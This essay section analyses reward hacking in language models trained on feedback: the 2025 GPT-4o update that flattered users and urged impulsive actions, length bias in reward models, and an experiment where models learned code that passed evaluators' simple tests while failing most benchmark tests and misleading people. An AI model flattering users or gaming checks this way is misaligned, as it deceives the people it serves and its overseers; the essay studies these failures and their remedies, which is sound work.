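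### Flattery

The raters who rewarded hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout saw clearly what the agent had done. The closest counterpart in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

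OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each beneficial when judged alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model toward them. OpenAI published no numbers and no test with the signal removed, so this explanation remains the company's own diagnosis.

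Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and followed the users' judgment. Those users were the people being flattered, so more feedback of that kind would have reinforced the mistake, just as each new batch of labels in Pong kept rewarding hits.

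In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback, a passage that the software blogger Willison (2025) highlighted at the time. This mistake differs from the one in Breakout, where raters had nothing to gain from the outcome and used a poor stand-in for the score. ChatGPT users click on what feels good now and may want something else a month later. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", since OpenAI's written rules tell its models not to flatter.

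Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users has led production systems to mislead people, but they consider feedback from annotators, which ordinary RLHF uses, importantly different. They think Wen and colleagues' experiment reveals little about whether annotators' feedback creates the same incentive, or how strongly. Annotators have written instructions and no stake in being told they are right, but flattery can still influence them. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which human evaluators approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, wordy or flattering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups flattery with wordiness and fabricated reasoning as complementary ways of raising the learned reward without raising the true one. That describes the result reasonably well, but the remedies differ, because fabricated reasoning becomes less rewarding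 when the judge can check it, while flattery is already visible.

### Longer answers

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed raters two clips with the same number of steps, so length could not affect a comparison. They also removed early endings so that the agent couldn't prolong or shorten an episode. A language model controls when its answer ends, and raters compare answers of different lengths.

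Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its quality *q* plus a small bonus *b* for each of its *n* tokens. The difference between two answers is then

$$r_1 - r_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + b\,(n_1 - n_2)$$

The last term is always zero for clips of equal length, so it can't affect a choice between them, but it can affect a choice between texts of different lengths. If *b* is 0.01, an answer that is 50 tokens longer gains 0.5 in reward. At a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by *e*⁵, or about 150, even if the extra tokens add nothing.

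Reward models probably do learn a bonus for length. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that policies optimised in the InstructGPT setting gave very long answers when a short one would have been better. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a policy exploited a reward model trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, by writing longer answers of lower quality. In OpenAI's Reddit summaries, however, length explained only a small part of the trained model's lead over human writers.

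Gao and colleagues give two explanations of how a reward model could come to overvalue length. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and the reward model, trained on few answers beyond that point, extrapolates the trend. This error comes from missing data, as in Pong. Alternatively, informative answers may tend to be long, so that length predicts quality without causing it. The policy can then add words without adding information.

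Length bias is only partly a fault of the set-up. Comparing answers of different lengths shows whether raters like length, which they sometimes have good reason to, whereas comparing equally long robot clips could not show whether raters wanted an episode to continue. But the set-up also lets a model exploit that preference. OpenAI's 2019 experiments on cheerful and vivid writing prevented this by fixing every continuation at 24 tokens, but an assistant that had to answer every question in the same number of words would be useless. Developers of language models therefore have to correct for length in the reward itself. Wolf and colleagues cite work that separates the part of a reward signal due to length from the part due to content.

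### What a pretrained model already knows

An Atari agent starts with random moves, so it can exploit a loophole in its reward only after finding it by chance. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about people. Its training text already includes flattery, sales copy, confident nonsense and answers padded to look thorough, so reinforcement learning only has to make it produce them more often.

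A KL penalty is good at stopping gibberish but weak against bad habits that are common in ordinary writing. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in one reply out of a hundred. A policy that always flatters, but does so in the same way the starting model does, has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from that model. In 2019, an OpenAI team set its target divergence for cheerful continuations at 10. A policy that repeats one word for a whole paragraph would diverge far more, because the starting model almost never does that.

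The parallel with 2017 is closest for reward models that extrapolate badly, where Gao and colleagues plotted the same rise and collapse that appeared in the frozen Atari reward models. It is looser for flattery and persuasion, so developers may find these newer failures harder to spot. Anyone watching a Pong agent rally forever can see that something is wrong, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators found the wrong answers convincing. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on theirs.

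### Programs as graders

Some language models now learn from programs that check their answers, and they can exploit those too. This failure has more in common with the boat in CoastRunners than with the failures of RLHF. A programmer writes the rule, which gives reward exactly as written, so any loophole is there from the start of training. The problem doesn't come from a rater's mislabelling or a reward model's wrong guess about unfamiliar text. New human comparisons can't fix it because nothing in the system learns from them, so someone has to rewrite the check.

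Wen and colleagues documented one case in the programming half of their experiment. In a pilot study, evaluators judged programs by running about 2.4 simple tests on each. The researchers imitated this with an automatic reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The full benchmark had 34 tests per problem on average. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, and its incorrect programs often passed every test that evaluators made up on the spot. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's.

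The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied even more on tests. Chandna and colleagues note that the set-up may have caused part of this, because it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which would encourage dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

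The reward wasn't purely hand-written, since the researchers chose the two tests to mimic people, which is why the loophole in the program also worked on the evaluators. But as in the boat race, the immediate fault was a short rule that covered only part of the goal, and a longer list of tests would have closed much of the gap. When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness, the models' answers improved and misled people far less often. Language models had this kind of problem before anyone learned rewards for them at scale. Wen and colleagues list earlier cases, including a 2017 summariser that maximised ROUGE, an automatic score, with barely readable text.

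### How far the remedies reach

Developers can fairly reply that they have contained several of these failures. Repeated labelling is the clearest success. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate its benefit. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round covers only *d*/*k*, and the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

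The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with ln *k*, so the second round adds 0.69 β*d*, the third 0.41 β*d* and the fourth 0.29 β*d*. Wolf and colleagues later simulated four rounds and saw little further gain after the third, which is consistent with the formula, though Gao and colleagues had warned that it must fail at some number of rounds. Retraining doesn't change α, so by this account it does nothing about noise in the reward model. The benefit also depends on the new labels being right, and in ChatGPT the new signal came from users who liked the flattery.

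Giving judges more information addresses a different part of the problem. With the same kind of reward model, the policy stayed near chance when judges didn't have the full passage and reached 72 percent when they did. Checking raters' judgements as they come in, as the 2020 summarisation team did, probably helps too. Neither measure helps when judges have no practical way to check an answer, however careful they are.

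The evidence on penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score. Its effect was the same as stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on their settings, and they could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update, which descends from TRPO's, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the KL penalty with a reward for variety alone, much like the entropy bonus of 2017. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable even on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but with the entropy reward a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised badly at a divergence where models of two other sizes had not. The two results are compatible, because a penalty keeps the policy out of regions where the reward model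 is unreliable but does not make the reward model more reliable there.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added a remedy outside the training loop. It now plans to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, based on testers' judgement if necessary, even when measurements and user feedback are favourable.
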